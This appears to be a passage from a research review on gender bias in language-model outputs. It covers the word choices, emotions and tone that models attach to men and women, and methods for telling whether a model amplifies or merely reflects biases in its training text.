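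When the prompt specified no personality, Hindi texts leaned further toward male than English ones for five of the six models. Grammar may contribute, since Hindi marks gender on verbs and adjectives. Personality had the same general effects in both languages, but they were weaker in Hindi.

### Short tests and longer texts

Many standard bias tests use short tasks, such as completing a sentence, answering a multiple-choice question or comparing the likelihood of two sentences. These tests are inexpensive to run and easy to score, but they may not predict what a model writes in ordinary use. According to Muthukumarana and colleagues, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and scores on longer, realistic texts, including bedtime stories. The two could still be related, but this result leaves little reason to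 infer one from the other.

A forced choice limits the model to options it might never use in its own writing, and it can mix several preferences together. In another experiment, which illustrates the second problem, Ding and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences built from 108 descriptive words, such as sentences about the most empathetic or most intelligent person. In English, Chinese and Japanese, the communal words showed hardly any gender lean, although ChatGPT had picked communal words more often for women in the earlier task.

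The two results may be compatible. By the rules of probability, if both tasks drew on the same associations, their scores would be related as follows:

**P(she | word) / P(he | word) = [ P(word | woman) / P(word | man) ] × [ P(she) / P(he) ]**

The last factor is the model's overall tendency to choose one pronoun over the other. If ChatGPT generally favored "he", this factor would be below 1 and would lower every word's score, which could cancel out the communal words' lean toward women. Someone who ran only the pronoun test might conclude that ChatGPT did not associate warmth with women, even though it did when choosing descriptions.

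In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) used 12 models, from older embedding models to recent ones, to place about 103,000 English words and phrases on a scale from female to male. A term's position depended on how its embedding compared with those of pairs such as "she" and "he". They then compared these positions with people's ratings of how concrete each term was, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

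In all 12 models, more abstract terms tended to lean male. The average concreteness was 3.42 for the most feminine tenth of the terms and 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Among words for communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and leaned female, while "justify" and "vindicate" were abstract and leaned male. The average correlation was only −0.17, so abstractness explains about 3% of the variation in a term's gender lean.

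Whether a word leaned male or female also depended on its part of speech. Verbs and adverbs leaned male, and nouns for things leaned female. Adjectives did not lean male, even though they were fairly abstract. If models do use more verbs when writing about men, the many studies that count only adjectives would miss it.

Guilbeault and Desikan also analysed word-association games, in which people and three chatbots gave the first words they associated with a cue. More abstract cues tended to get more masculine answers. The average correlation was −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral, compared with −0.18 for people.

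These results don't show that models describe men in more abstract terms, because the analysis of parts of speech excluded nouns for people and the association games didn't ask for descriptions of anyone. Guilbeault and Desikan cite an analysis of over half a million LinkedIn recommendations in which men were more likely to receive abstract praise and women concrete praise. Researchers could check generated letters for the same pattern by scoring every word with existing concreteness ratings.

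### Where the studies agree and differ

The best-supported result is that models use communal words more for women than for men. This pattern appears in reference letters, teacher evaluations, word choices in several languages and bedtime stories, so a flaw in any one method is unlikely to explain it. Agentic words are clearly more common for men in the letters and in most models' stories, but not in Soundararajan and Delany's sentences. Words about appearance are often more common for women, as with "beautiful" in early tests of GPT-3 and in GPT-4's self-descriptions. Most of that evidence comes from prompts that leave room for a physical description, and the pattern may be weaker in professional documents.

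The results for competence words are less consistent. Ability words lean male by 13% in the bedtime stories, and standout words lean male in most of the multilingual results. But the ratios for ability and standout words in the letters are only 1.08 and 1.06, and praise for excellence was balanced between men and women in the teacher evaluations. The lexicons may explain part of the disagreement, since "ability", "standout" and "excellence" cover different words.

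Newer models are not consistently more even-handed. ChatGPT 4's ratios were closer to 1 than ChatGPT 3.5's, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger gap in its bedtime stories than any of the older models. The studies' figures can't be combined into a trend because their prompts and word lists differ too much.

Some results contradict the stereotype. Cheng and colleagues found that "independent" was a top word only for women in GPT-3.5's personas, and "friendly" was a top word for men. "Leader" and "powerful" were top words only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that efforts to reduce bias produced these words, but they could not test this because OpenAI had not published its methods. They also argue that such praise can reinforce a stereotype. If a model calls only women independent, this implies that independence is worth mentioning in a woman but can be assumed in a man.

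Words about morality are a different kind of exception in the bedtime stories. The instructions for the study's human raters treated honesty and fairness as communal, yet words for high morality were slightly more frequent in stories for sons, and words for low morality were 19% more frequent. Perhaps the stories for sons have more villains and more occasions for the hero to do the right thing.

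## Which emotions and tones do models tie to each gender?

Models tend to name anger and pride as their emotions when they play a man, and more often name sadness, fear and joy when they play a woman. They also tend to write warmer messages to women and more direct ones to men. It is less clear whether they write more positively about women or about men.

These findings concern three different things: the emotions a character feels (a woman weeps in a story), the tone a text takes towards the person it describes (a reference letter praises her), and the tone it takes towards its reader (a message urges her to install solar panels). A text can combine these in any way. For example, a warm message to a woman might describe an angry man. A measure of one is therefore weak evidence about the others.

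### Measuring emotion and tone

An emotion lexicon lists words under emotions such as anger or joy. Counting these words, like counting agentic words, misses what is shown through action in a story, such as a man slamming a door.

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. It scores the whole text, not the attitude towards the person in it, so it may label "She lost her son in the flood and rebuilt the school alone" as negative, although the sentence is admiring.

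Regard is the social standing that a text gives a person, and it can differ from sentiment. For example, "She was a delightful cleaner who never dared ask for a raise" is cheerful but doesn't make her look important. Regard classifiers learn from sentences that people have labelled for regard, so they can pick up the labellers' views, such as which jobs deserve respect. The studies below mostly measure emotion or sentiment instead.

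There are at least two kinds of formality score. Islam used a classifier trained on formal and informal versions of online answers. Another score, the F-measure (unrelated to the F1 score for accuracy), compares noun-like with verb-like words and rates text with more nouns as more formal, so even a shopping list would score high.

Researchers can also ask a model which emotion a man or a woman would feel. The answers are easy to count, but this is another forced choice, even though a person might feel both anger and sadness.

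Any of these tools can make more mistakes for one gender than the other. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested lexicons, classifiers and language models on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where users tag their own posts with a mood. All three kinds of tool made more errors on men's posts. In a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, human readers also chose the wrong emotion more often for male writers (27.8% of the time) than for female writers (23.6%).

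Such errors can create a gender gap where none exists. Suppose equal shares of men and women express sadness, and a classifier misses a share *e* of the women's cases and *e* + Δ of the men's. Women will then appear sadder by:

**k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1**

If the classifier misses 20% of the women's cases and 30% of the men's, *k* is 0.8/0.7 − 1, or about 14%. Smirnov and colleagues found that *k* exceeded 10% for nearly half of their combinations of tool and mood. They studied text written by men, not text about men, so the problem carries over to generated text only if models writing as men imitate how men express emotion.

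### Anger for men, sadness for women

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of the emotions models attribute to men and women, and it used direct questions. The researchers took 7,586 descriptions of events from ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people recalled times they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. For each event, they told five models (GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) to take on the identity of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. They used three wordings of the instruction, which produced 227,580 answers, and kept the 212,936 that were a single word.

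| Emotion | Men | Women | Ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 | 2.35 |
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 | 1.87 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 | 1.57 |
| Regret | 3,631 | 2,611 | 1.39 |
| Disappointment | 5,567 | 6,441 | 0.86 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 | 0.84 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 | 0.68 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 | 0.65 |

Each gender had the same number of prompts, so these are close to frequency ratios. They are much further from 1 than most of the ratios for adjectives in generated letters and stories. The gaps were in the same direction in all five models but varied in size. Llama 2 70B named anger 3,270 times for men and 645 times for women, while Mistral 7B had the smallest gaps overall.

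When the models attributed anger to men, they also attributed it to women in the same event 53% of the time. These roughly 7,000 cases account for nearly all the anger attributed to women. If the prompts differed only in gender, the models rarely attributed anger to a woman without also attributing it to a man in the same event.

One event was a serious argument with someone dear. Llama 2 7B attributed anger to a man in this situation and sadness to a woman. Its explanation was that his natural instinct would be to defend himself, while she would feel a sense of loss. The real person who described this event was a woman, and she reported feeling anger.

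Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues checked the answers of Llama 2 13B against the emotions that people had reported, this time limiting the model to the survey's seven emotions. For a male persona, the model labelled 93% of the anger events as anger (its recall), but only 51% of its anger answers were correct (its precision). Dividing recall by precision gives the number of times the model named an emotion for every time a person had reported it:

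| | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Male persona | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Female persona | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The model therefore named anger far too often when answering as a man. When answering as a woman, it named anger too rarely and sadness about twice as often as it should have. The researchers conclude that the pattern comes from stereotypes, not from men's and women's real experiences. The check shows that the model misjudged these events. But the survey asked people for an example of each emotion, so it contains about the same number of events for all seven and cannot show how often men and women get angry in daily life.

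The instructions may also have exaggerated the gaps. One was to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", when gender was the only detail given about the identity. This could reasonably mean answering as a typical man or woman.

### Later tests of attributed emotions

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) used the same events with four somewhat newer models and personas from 110 countries. When the persona included a gender, the models assigned anger and shame more often to men, sadness and fear more often to women, and joy at similar rates to both. Their answers also varied with the persona's nationality. For a big fight with parents, Gemma 2 assigned anger to an American persona and sadness to a Zambian one.

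In *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), a study of romantic AI companions, Llama models playing a husband or boyfriend chose anger more often in one experiment than those playing a female or gender-neutral partner. In scenarios about abuse, the male personas also chose anger more often than a model with no persona, while the other personas matched that model. In scenarios about control, the male personas matched it. A gap between male and female personas can therefore come from a change in either one. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, scored almost zero on emotional stereotyping.

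Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, found almost no gender difference in the emotions that models attribute to people. They gave six models 1,000 captions, each describing a person in a photograph, and asked how the person felt. Each caption had a male and a female version, and the models could choose several of 26 emotions. None of the models showed a significant gender difference for anger or sadness, and GPT-5-mini showed none for any emotion. Only four of the 155 tests they could run were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

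Their test compared the total counts for men and women. Comparing each caption with its own gender-swapped version would have been more sensitive, so they may have missed small differences. But for common emotions, gaps like those in the 2024 study would have been hard to miss.

Newer models may be less stereotyped, but the task probably explains much of the difference in results. The two 2025 tests that reached opposite conclusions both included GPT-4o-mini and versions of Mistral 7B. Herbert and colleagues asked models about another person in a described scene and did not tell them to stay true to an identity. They also let models choose anger and sadness together. The evidence that models link anger to men and sadness to women is therefore strongest when a model plays a gendered persona and has to pick one emotion.

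### How stable is the pattern across models?

Researchers can test whether a model gives male and female characters different emotions by having it write stories instead of asking it directly. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, six models that accept images as well as text wrote about a man and a woman in the same scene, such as a couple planning their careers or two teammates in a dispute. Each model received 1,440 prompts, half about conflict and half about cooperation. The researchers used the NRC Emotion Lexicon to count emotion words in the sentences about each character, and a classifier to label those sentences as positive or negative.

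All the figures below are the men's average minus the women's, so a negative number means more for women:

| Model | Emotion words per story | Sentences with the character as subject | Positive sentences, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −3.2 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | −3.0 | −0.3 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −3.0 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
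| GPT-4o | −1.5 | 0.0 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.6 | 1.0 | −4.2 |

Five models used more emotion words for women, while Gemini used more for men. The pictures don't seem to explain Gemini's reversal, because it remained when the researchers removed the image (odds ratio 4.1) or replaced it with a blank one (1.5).

The reversal may partly reflect how much Gemini wrote about each character, because the measure is a count rather than a rate, and men were the subject of about one more sentence per story than women. This explanation doesn't fit the two Qwen models, which gave women more emotion words even though men were the subject slightly more often.

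The gaps are also small compared with the ordinary differences between two characters. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, two women in the same story differed by 13.8 emotion words on average, two men by 13.7, and a man and a woman by 16.9. Most of the difference between a story's characters therefore comes from their roles in the plot.

These results cover how much emotion the characters show, not which emotions, so they neither confirm nor contradict the link between men and anger. A researcher who tested only Gemini would have reached the opposite conclusion about which gender's characters show more emotion, so results from one model should not be generalized to all models.

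### Tone towards a character

Positive sentences were associated more with women than with men in all six models, though only barely in two. (The paper's text describes Gemini as an exception, but its results table gives Gemini the strongest association with women.) This pattern is only partial evidence of a better tone towards women, since a sentence like "Emma laughed with delight" counts as positive because Emma is happy, whatever the narrator thinks of her.

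Text can also have a positive tone while using fewer words for agency or competence. GPT-4o's sentences about women were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be positive than its sentences about men. In its personality profiles, warmth's share of the warmth and competence words was 3.9 points higher for women. "Kind" and "brilliant" are both positive, so a sentiment score barely distinguishes a woman praised for kindness from a man praised for brilliance. A researcher who measured only sentiment might conclude that the model favoured women.

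Social status is closer to regard. Other language models judged which character in each story had higher status. GPT-4o and Gemini gave women the higher status more often, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. With one judge, the gap was 13 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. With another, it was 25 and 22. For the smaller Qwen model, the direction of the gap also depended on the judge.

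Wan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in reference letters, where ChatGPT's letters for men had a higher share of positive sentences than its letters for women. The type of text may matter, because a letter praises one candidate while a story gives both characters good and bad moments. So far, there is no consistent evidence that models write more positively about either gender.

### Tone towards a reader

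Islam's energy messages, written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, urged men or women to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The simplest prompts gave only the reader's gender and age group and the position to promote. These are the odds ratios for the 48 messages they produced:

| Lexicon | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 1.44 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Leadership | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
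| Masculine | 1.39 | 2.01 | 1.14 |
| Ability | 2.66 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Professional | 0.43 | 1.15 | 3.58 |
| Standout | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Feminine | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Communal | 0.43 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Personal | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The agentic ratios are much larger than the 1.18 in Wan and colleagues' letters, but they are based on very few words. If the messages contained 32 lexicon words for men and 36 for women, eight agentic words for men and two for women would give Mistral's 4.20 with Islam's smoothing. With the same totals, two professional words for men and none for women would give 3.58. The safest reading is that agentic words leaned male and personal words, such as "home" and "family", leaned female in all three models. The other rows are mostly noise or inconsistent between models.

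The better evidence comes from 1,320 messages whose prompts also specified a theme and a US region. Islam scored the messages on two of the eleven themes, future generations and support for climate policy, with a classifier that assigns probabilities to 27 emotions and a neutral category. Llama's messages about future generations scored 0.31 for caring when they addressed women and 0.15 when they addressed men. GPT-4o's messages about climate policy scored higher for optimism when they addressed women (0.28 against 0.19) and higher for approval when they addressed men (0.46 against 0.37).

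Of the 168 possible comparisons, 25 were significant, about three times as many as chance would produce. But 11 of the 25 involve emotions that averaged less than 1% for both genders. Llama's score for grief, for example, was 0.0008 for women and 0.0006 for men. No reader would notice that difference, and it is weak evidence that the model addresses women more sorrowfully.

Islam also measured persuasive style with an index that adds three parts:

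- Agency compares verbs that show a person in control with verbs that do not, from −1 to 1.
- Certainty compares words such as "will" and "must" with hedges such as "might" and "could", also from −1 to 1.
- Commands add 0.1 for each imperative verb.

Messages to men scored higher on certainty than messages to women for all three models, which is the clearest result. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the other two models had similar gaps. The overall index was significantly higher for men with GPT-4o and Llama but not with Mistral. Agency differed significantly only for GPT-4o (0.60 for men, 0.42 for women). Mistral used slightly more commands with women, so it is too broad to say that the models are more assertive towards men.

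The word lists make even the certainty result somewhat doubtful. Islam counts "can" as a hedge, so a message to women scores lower for including the slogan "Together, we can power progress". If models use "we can" more often to rally women, the index would count this as hesitancy. The agency part has errors too. One message to older men received the highest possible agency score, apparently because the software mislabeled "storms" as a verb in a sentence about worsening weather.

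Llama wrote significantly more formal messages to women than to men, but the other two models showed no significant difference in formality.

### Persuading women and men

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* covers more models and more ordinary requests. The researchers asked 13 models for 150 pairs of personal messages, such as a request to swap shifts with "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". They also asked for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience, but dropped GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 from this part because these models often refused.

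Llama 3.3 mentioned careers, a challenge and a new skill when it wrote to a brother about learning a language together, but quality time and an exciting journey when it wrote to a sister.

GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, with scores from −3 to 3. Across the models, texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, communal and emotional, and those for men more direct, agentic and logical. When a Qwen model replaced GPT-4o as the judge of Llama's texts, the pattern across the 19 qualities stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

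Newer models were not clearly better, and GPT-5 had a significantly larger total gap than GPT-4.1 in the messages. GPT-5-mini showed similar differences when it answered in 15 other languages, although their size varied.

People also found the texts for women warmer and those for men more direct on average, but they judged only Llama 3.3's texts. Seven volunteers rated the messages, with two ratings per pair, and eleven crowd workers rated the arguments, with three per pair.

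The raters rarely agreed about individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.1 to 0.2, far below the 0.667 needed for even tentative conclusions. The check supports an average difference in tone for one model, but a reader who saw a single pair would often notice no difference or the opposite one.

The prompts may have encouraged the models to tailor their texts. One study's prompts described the model as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", and Islam's prompts also asked for messages aimed at a particular group. Both studies therefore show how models adapt persuasion when they know the reader's gender, but not how models describe women and men or whether the same gaps would appear in response to a plain request for information.

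### The user's own wording

A model can also change its tone in response to how the user writes. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested this at Johns Hopkins University with 427 real requests for work emails, job applications and resignation letters. They studied the wording of the request, not the gender of a character or reader.

They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more common in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). The other removed these features. Four models then answered both versions.

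The replies to the version with these features generally used shorter words and were easier to read. The researchers report style results for GPT-4, whose replies to this version were also less formal for all three kinds of document. The number of words differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. Politeness and clout, a measure of how confident and authoritative the writing sounds, did not differ significantly. However, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) describes a preliminary test in which a model usually judged the replies to the male-associated version more authoritative and competent.

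The models may simply have copied the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this, pointing out that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and usually much less. But replies also vary for other reasons, such as their subject, so copying could explain most of the average gap between the two versions while explaining little of the total variation.

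The paper's own example suggests another explanation. The model answered the direct request with an email straight away. When the request began "Let's compose an email together", the model first replied that it would be happy to help, then gave a draft. If the scores include such introductions, part of the difference in formality comes from them and not from the email the user would send.

The replies depended on the wording of the request. Adding a man's or woman's name had no consistent effect, so a man who writes "maybe we could" would presumably get the same kind of reply as a woman who does. The effect of wording is probably smaller in everyday use, because the rewritten requests combined several features that are uncommon in real ones. In WildChat, the collection of conversations that supplied the requests, only about 5% of prompts contained hedges and fewer than 1% contained tag questions.

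## How could one tell amplification from reflection?

If a model calls women "warm" more often than men, it may be repeating an association from its training text at the original strength, exaggerating it, or showing an effect of post-training. The output alone fits all three explanations, so researchers have to compare it with a baseline. Whether the output looks exaggerated can depend on which baseline they choose.

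### Three views

The case for reflection starts from how pretraining works. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is larger the less probable the model considered the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the training text continues with "she" 60% of the time and "he" 40%. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q*, the average penalty is:

**−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)**

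Suppose a word goes with one gender in 60% of its uses in the training text, and a model predicts that gender with probability *q*. The model's average loss, −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), is lowest, at 0.673, when *q* is 0.6. It rises to 0.696 at 0.7 and 0.984 at 0.9. A model that exaggerated the association would predict its training text less well, so pretraining should push *q* back towards 0.6.

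A model might amplify the associations in its training data because training is never perfect, and a model with little evidence can fall back on whatever usually goes together. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to label the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. Women appeared in about two-thirds of the cooking photos it learned from, but the system reported a woman in 84% of the new photos it labelled as cooking. Across 212 activities, the gender imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities where one gender already made up more than 70% of the training examples. Only 46% of the activities showed an increase, so the average comes from large increases in some of them.

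On the third view, post-training changes the pattern into one found in neither the training text nor society. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer, so the argument from the pretraining penalty does not apply to it. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that every post-training stage of the open model OLMo 3 made female characters more likely than in the pretrained model. The female share of characters mostly exceeded women's share of real US workers, and the fine-tuning data did not explain the change.

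All three views could be right about the same model, for different words or different stages of training. A researcher can tell them apart by plotting each adjective's log-odds ratio in the output against its log-odds ratio in the training text. If the model reflects the training text, the points fall near a line with a slope of 1. If it amplifies, the slope is steeper, so a word at −0.2 in the training text might be at −0.4 in the output. If it reshapes, some words fall off the line, for example because they lean toward one gender in the output but toward neither in the training text.

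A correlation cannot distinguish reflection from amplification. If a model doubled every log-odds ratio in the text it was compared with, the correlation between the two sets of ratios would still be 1. Lucy and Bamman found a correlation of 0.84 between topic differences in GPT-3's stories and those in novels, which shows that the patterns are similar but not that the differences are equally large.

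### Five baselines

Researchers can show that a model strengthened an association only by comparing its output with its training text. Developers of most commercial models keep that text private, and open collections are too large to analyse in full. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection used to train the first OLMo models. Researchers also have to decide which part of the text is relevant. A model might learn to write reference letters mostly from other letters, or mostly from biographies and obituaries, and its post-training examples also affect how it writes them.

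Comparing a model's text with human writing of the same kind is more practical, since it can show whether text would become more stereotyped if the model replaced the human writers. It can't show whether the model amplified or reflected its training text, which may have contained little writing of that kind. Close matches are also hard to find, because researchers can give a model the same biography twice with the gender changed, but people write real recommendation letters about candidates who differ in their jobs and achievements.

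Comparing a model's output with people's survey answers can show whether the model goes beyond what people believe. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Models mostly gave similar answers when asked directly. But when five general-purpose models generated scripts and other media, they gave 19 of the 22 roles to men more often than the survey implied. Men's average share of the roles was 66%, below the roughly 75% that studies of film and television report. The models therefore overrepresented men compared with people's beliefs, but not compared with human-made media.

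Those percentages are approximate because the researchers had to assume that "most often done by men" means 75% male. Ratings of adjectives are even harder to convert. If people rate "warm" as a feminine word, that does not imply any particular odds ratio in a reference letter.

Labour statistics can show whether the jobs a model gives its male and female characters match the real workforce. They can't be used to check adjectives such as "warm", because governments don't collect data on those traits. They can also be wrong about jobs. In India, the survey by Kazemi and colleagues correlated at 0.89 with official figures for five formal occupations but at only 0.42 for all twelve, and the researchers point out that official surveys undercount women in informal work. A match with the workforce also doesn't show that the model reflects its training text, because post-training might have corrected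 a shortage of women in that text.

The fifth baseline is the input document. In the gender-swapped biographies that Wan and colleagues used, the facts about the man and the woman are identical, so a consistent difference between the letters the model writes about them must come from how it responds to gender. This is good evidence that the model adds a difference to its input, but not that it amplifies one in its training text. If "warm" is used more often for women than for men in the training letters, a model that reflected that pattern perfectly would also use it more often for women when the biographies are the same.

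Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, scored one set of outputs against several baselines. They used FitBERT, a program that fills in blanks in sentences, to choose pronouns for various occupations. A positive score means that the link between occupation and gender is stronger than in the baseline:

| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
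| Wikipedia, part of the training text | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

The score against Wikipedia is only just above zero, given its margin of error of 0.031. The program chose "he" too often overall, so its negative score against labour statistics doesn't mean it was even-handed. Choosing "he" too often strengthened the link for some occupations and weakened it for others, and these effects largely cancelled out in the average.

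### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the mean difference between output share and training share. Thaler and colleagues calculated it from the share of texts about each occupation that were about women:

**Mean difference = (1/N) Σ (output share − training share)**

Here N is the number of occupations. For adjectives, the share would be the percentage of a word's uses that describe women. A positive result means that women's average share is higher in the model's output than in the training text, but stereotypes are not always stronger as a result. Suppose women's share rises from 90% to 95% for nurses and falls from 20% to 15% for engineers. Both stereotypes have become stronger, but the mean difference is zero.

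Zhao and colleagues avoid this by following whichever gender had more than half of the cases in the training data. Their share for an activity or word *o* and a gender *g* is:

**b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, men) + c(o, women)]**

Here c is the number of times the two occur together. The measure subtracts b in the training data from b in the output, for the majority gender only, and averages the differences. In the example, women's share of nurses and men's share of engineers each rise by 5 points, so the score is 5 points.

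This measure leaves out any word that the training text splits evenly between men and women. If "punctual" went from 50% male in the training text to 70% male in the model's output, it would add nothing to the score. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, criticise several measures of this type for failing on balanced data or missing reductions in bias. They propose instead measuring how well gender and the task can be predicted from each other.

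The measure also misleads when one gender is more common overall. A second set of photos that Zhao and colleagues used had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men made up about 71% of the people. Men appeared in 56% of the photos with ovens, and the measure treats ovens as leaning male because that share is above half, even though it is below 71%. The system then reported men in only 46% of the oven photos. Wang and Russakovsky point out that this strengthens the link between women and ovens, but the measure counts it as a 10-point reduction in bias. The odds ratio falls from roughly 0.5 to 0.3, which correctly shows a stronger female lean.

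The system also reported men too often overall, in 75.6% of photos instead of 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky corrected this, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all of it had come from the overreporting of men.

For adjectives, the best measure is therefore the difference between two log-odds ratios for the same word:

**Change = ln OR(output) − ln OR(baseline)**

If the change has the same sign as the baseline's log-odds ratio, the model has amplified the association. This measure does not depend on how much text is about each gender. Suppose the training text contains equal amounts about women and men, and 60% of the uses of "warm" describe women. If a model writes 1.5 times as much about women as about men but describes each gender exactly as the training text does, women's share of "warm" rises to 69%. Both share-based measures show a 9-point increase, while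 the odds ratio stays at about 0.67.

The next example uses invented numbers. A model's reference letters have an odds ratio of 0.70 for "warm", or a log-odds ratio of −0.36:

| Baseline | Odds ratio | Log-odds ratio | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training text | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.25 | amplified |
| Letters in the training text | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0 | reflected |
| Recent letters by people | 0.60 | −0.51 | +0.15 | weakened |
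| Gender-swapped biographies | 1.00 | 0 | −0.36 | added |

All four results correctly describe the same letters, so a claim that a model "amplifies bias" means little unless it includes the baseline.

The change also needs a confidence interval. If the samples are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With standard errors of 0.10 for the output and 0.02 for all the training text, the 95% interval for the change of −0.25 runs from −0.45 to −0.05. Finding a significant lean in the output but not in the baseline is not enough to show a change, because the baseline may have fewer examples.

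Choosing words for their extreme ratios in the model's output can also make reflection look like amplification. Those ratios are extreme partly by chance, so the same words' ratios in the training text will tend to be closer to 1 even if the model reflects that text perfectly. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the words before looking at the output, or by choosing them from one batch of output and measuring their ratios in another.

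### How choosing the likeliest word exaggerates

A model can learn the frequencies in its training text exactly and still produce exaggerated output. Suppose 60% of the uses of a word describe women, and the model has learned to follow that word with "she" with 60% probability and "he" with 40%. If the software picks the pronoun at random according to those probabilities, about 60% of the outputs will be about women, but if it always picks the more likely pronoun, all of them will be.

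Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a similar example with photos of female health workers, two-thirds of whom are nurses and the rest doctors. If nothing in the photos distinguishes nurses from doctors, "nurse" is the best guess for every photo, so a system optimized for accuracy labels everyone a nurse.

Lower temperatures fall between these extremes. The odds of "she" are 1.5 to 1, and a temperature of *T* raises them to the power of 1/*T*:

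| Temperature | Share of "she" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a model choose its most likely words more often than its own probabilities would. Alpaca's reference letters were generated at a temperature of 0.1, so they could contain much stronger associations than those probabilities do. This effect cannot explain the differences in ChatGPT's letters, which were generated at a temperature of 1.

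Matched prompts fix the gender and let the model choose the adjective. A low temperature, which favors the most likely words, can then either exaggerate an association or hide it. Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 30% and "kind" 25% for women, and the reverse for men. If it always chose the most likely word, it would call every woman "warm" and every man "kind". But if "kind" were the most likely word for both, at 50% for men and 30% for women, it would call everyone "kind" and the difference would disappear.

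Machine translation provides a real example. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence. Sampling recovered 35% of the uses of "she" and 33% of the uses of "her" in the reference translations, while beam search recovered only 4% and 2%. Beam search often replaced female pronouns with male ones, but never the reverse.

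Exaggeration can also build up if new models learn from the output of earlier ones. Taori and Hashimoto simulated this with the photos of activities, using activities in which women made up 60–80% of the people. The first system labeled people as women about 90% of the time, compared with 70% in the data. After 16 rounds in which the system supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure reached 97%. They also tested text from GPT-2, but measured toxic language and repetition instead of gender. Repetition grew much more with beam search than with sampling that left out only the least likely words.

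### Prompts that differ from the training text

Even a comparison with the training data can mislead if the prompts differ from that data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied this problem in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. They used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations. They defined amplification as how much further women's share is from 50% in the generated images than in the training images.

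Differences between captions and prompts can make a model appear to strongly amplify a bias that it only reflects. Women appeared in 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption, but in only 10% of the generated images. The training captions often stated gender, especially when it was unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated it, compared with 30% of those for men. The prompts never stated gender. Among training images whose "engineer" captions also left it out, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

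The researchers then made the comparison fairer in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

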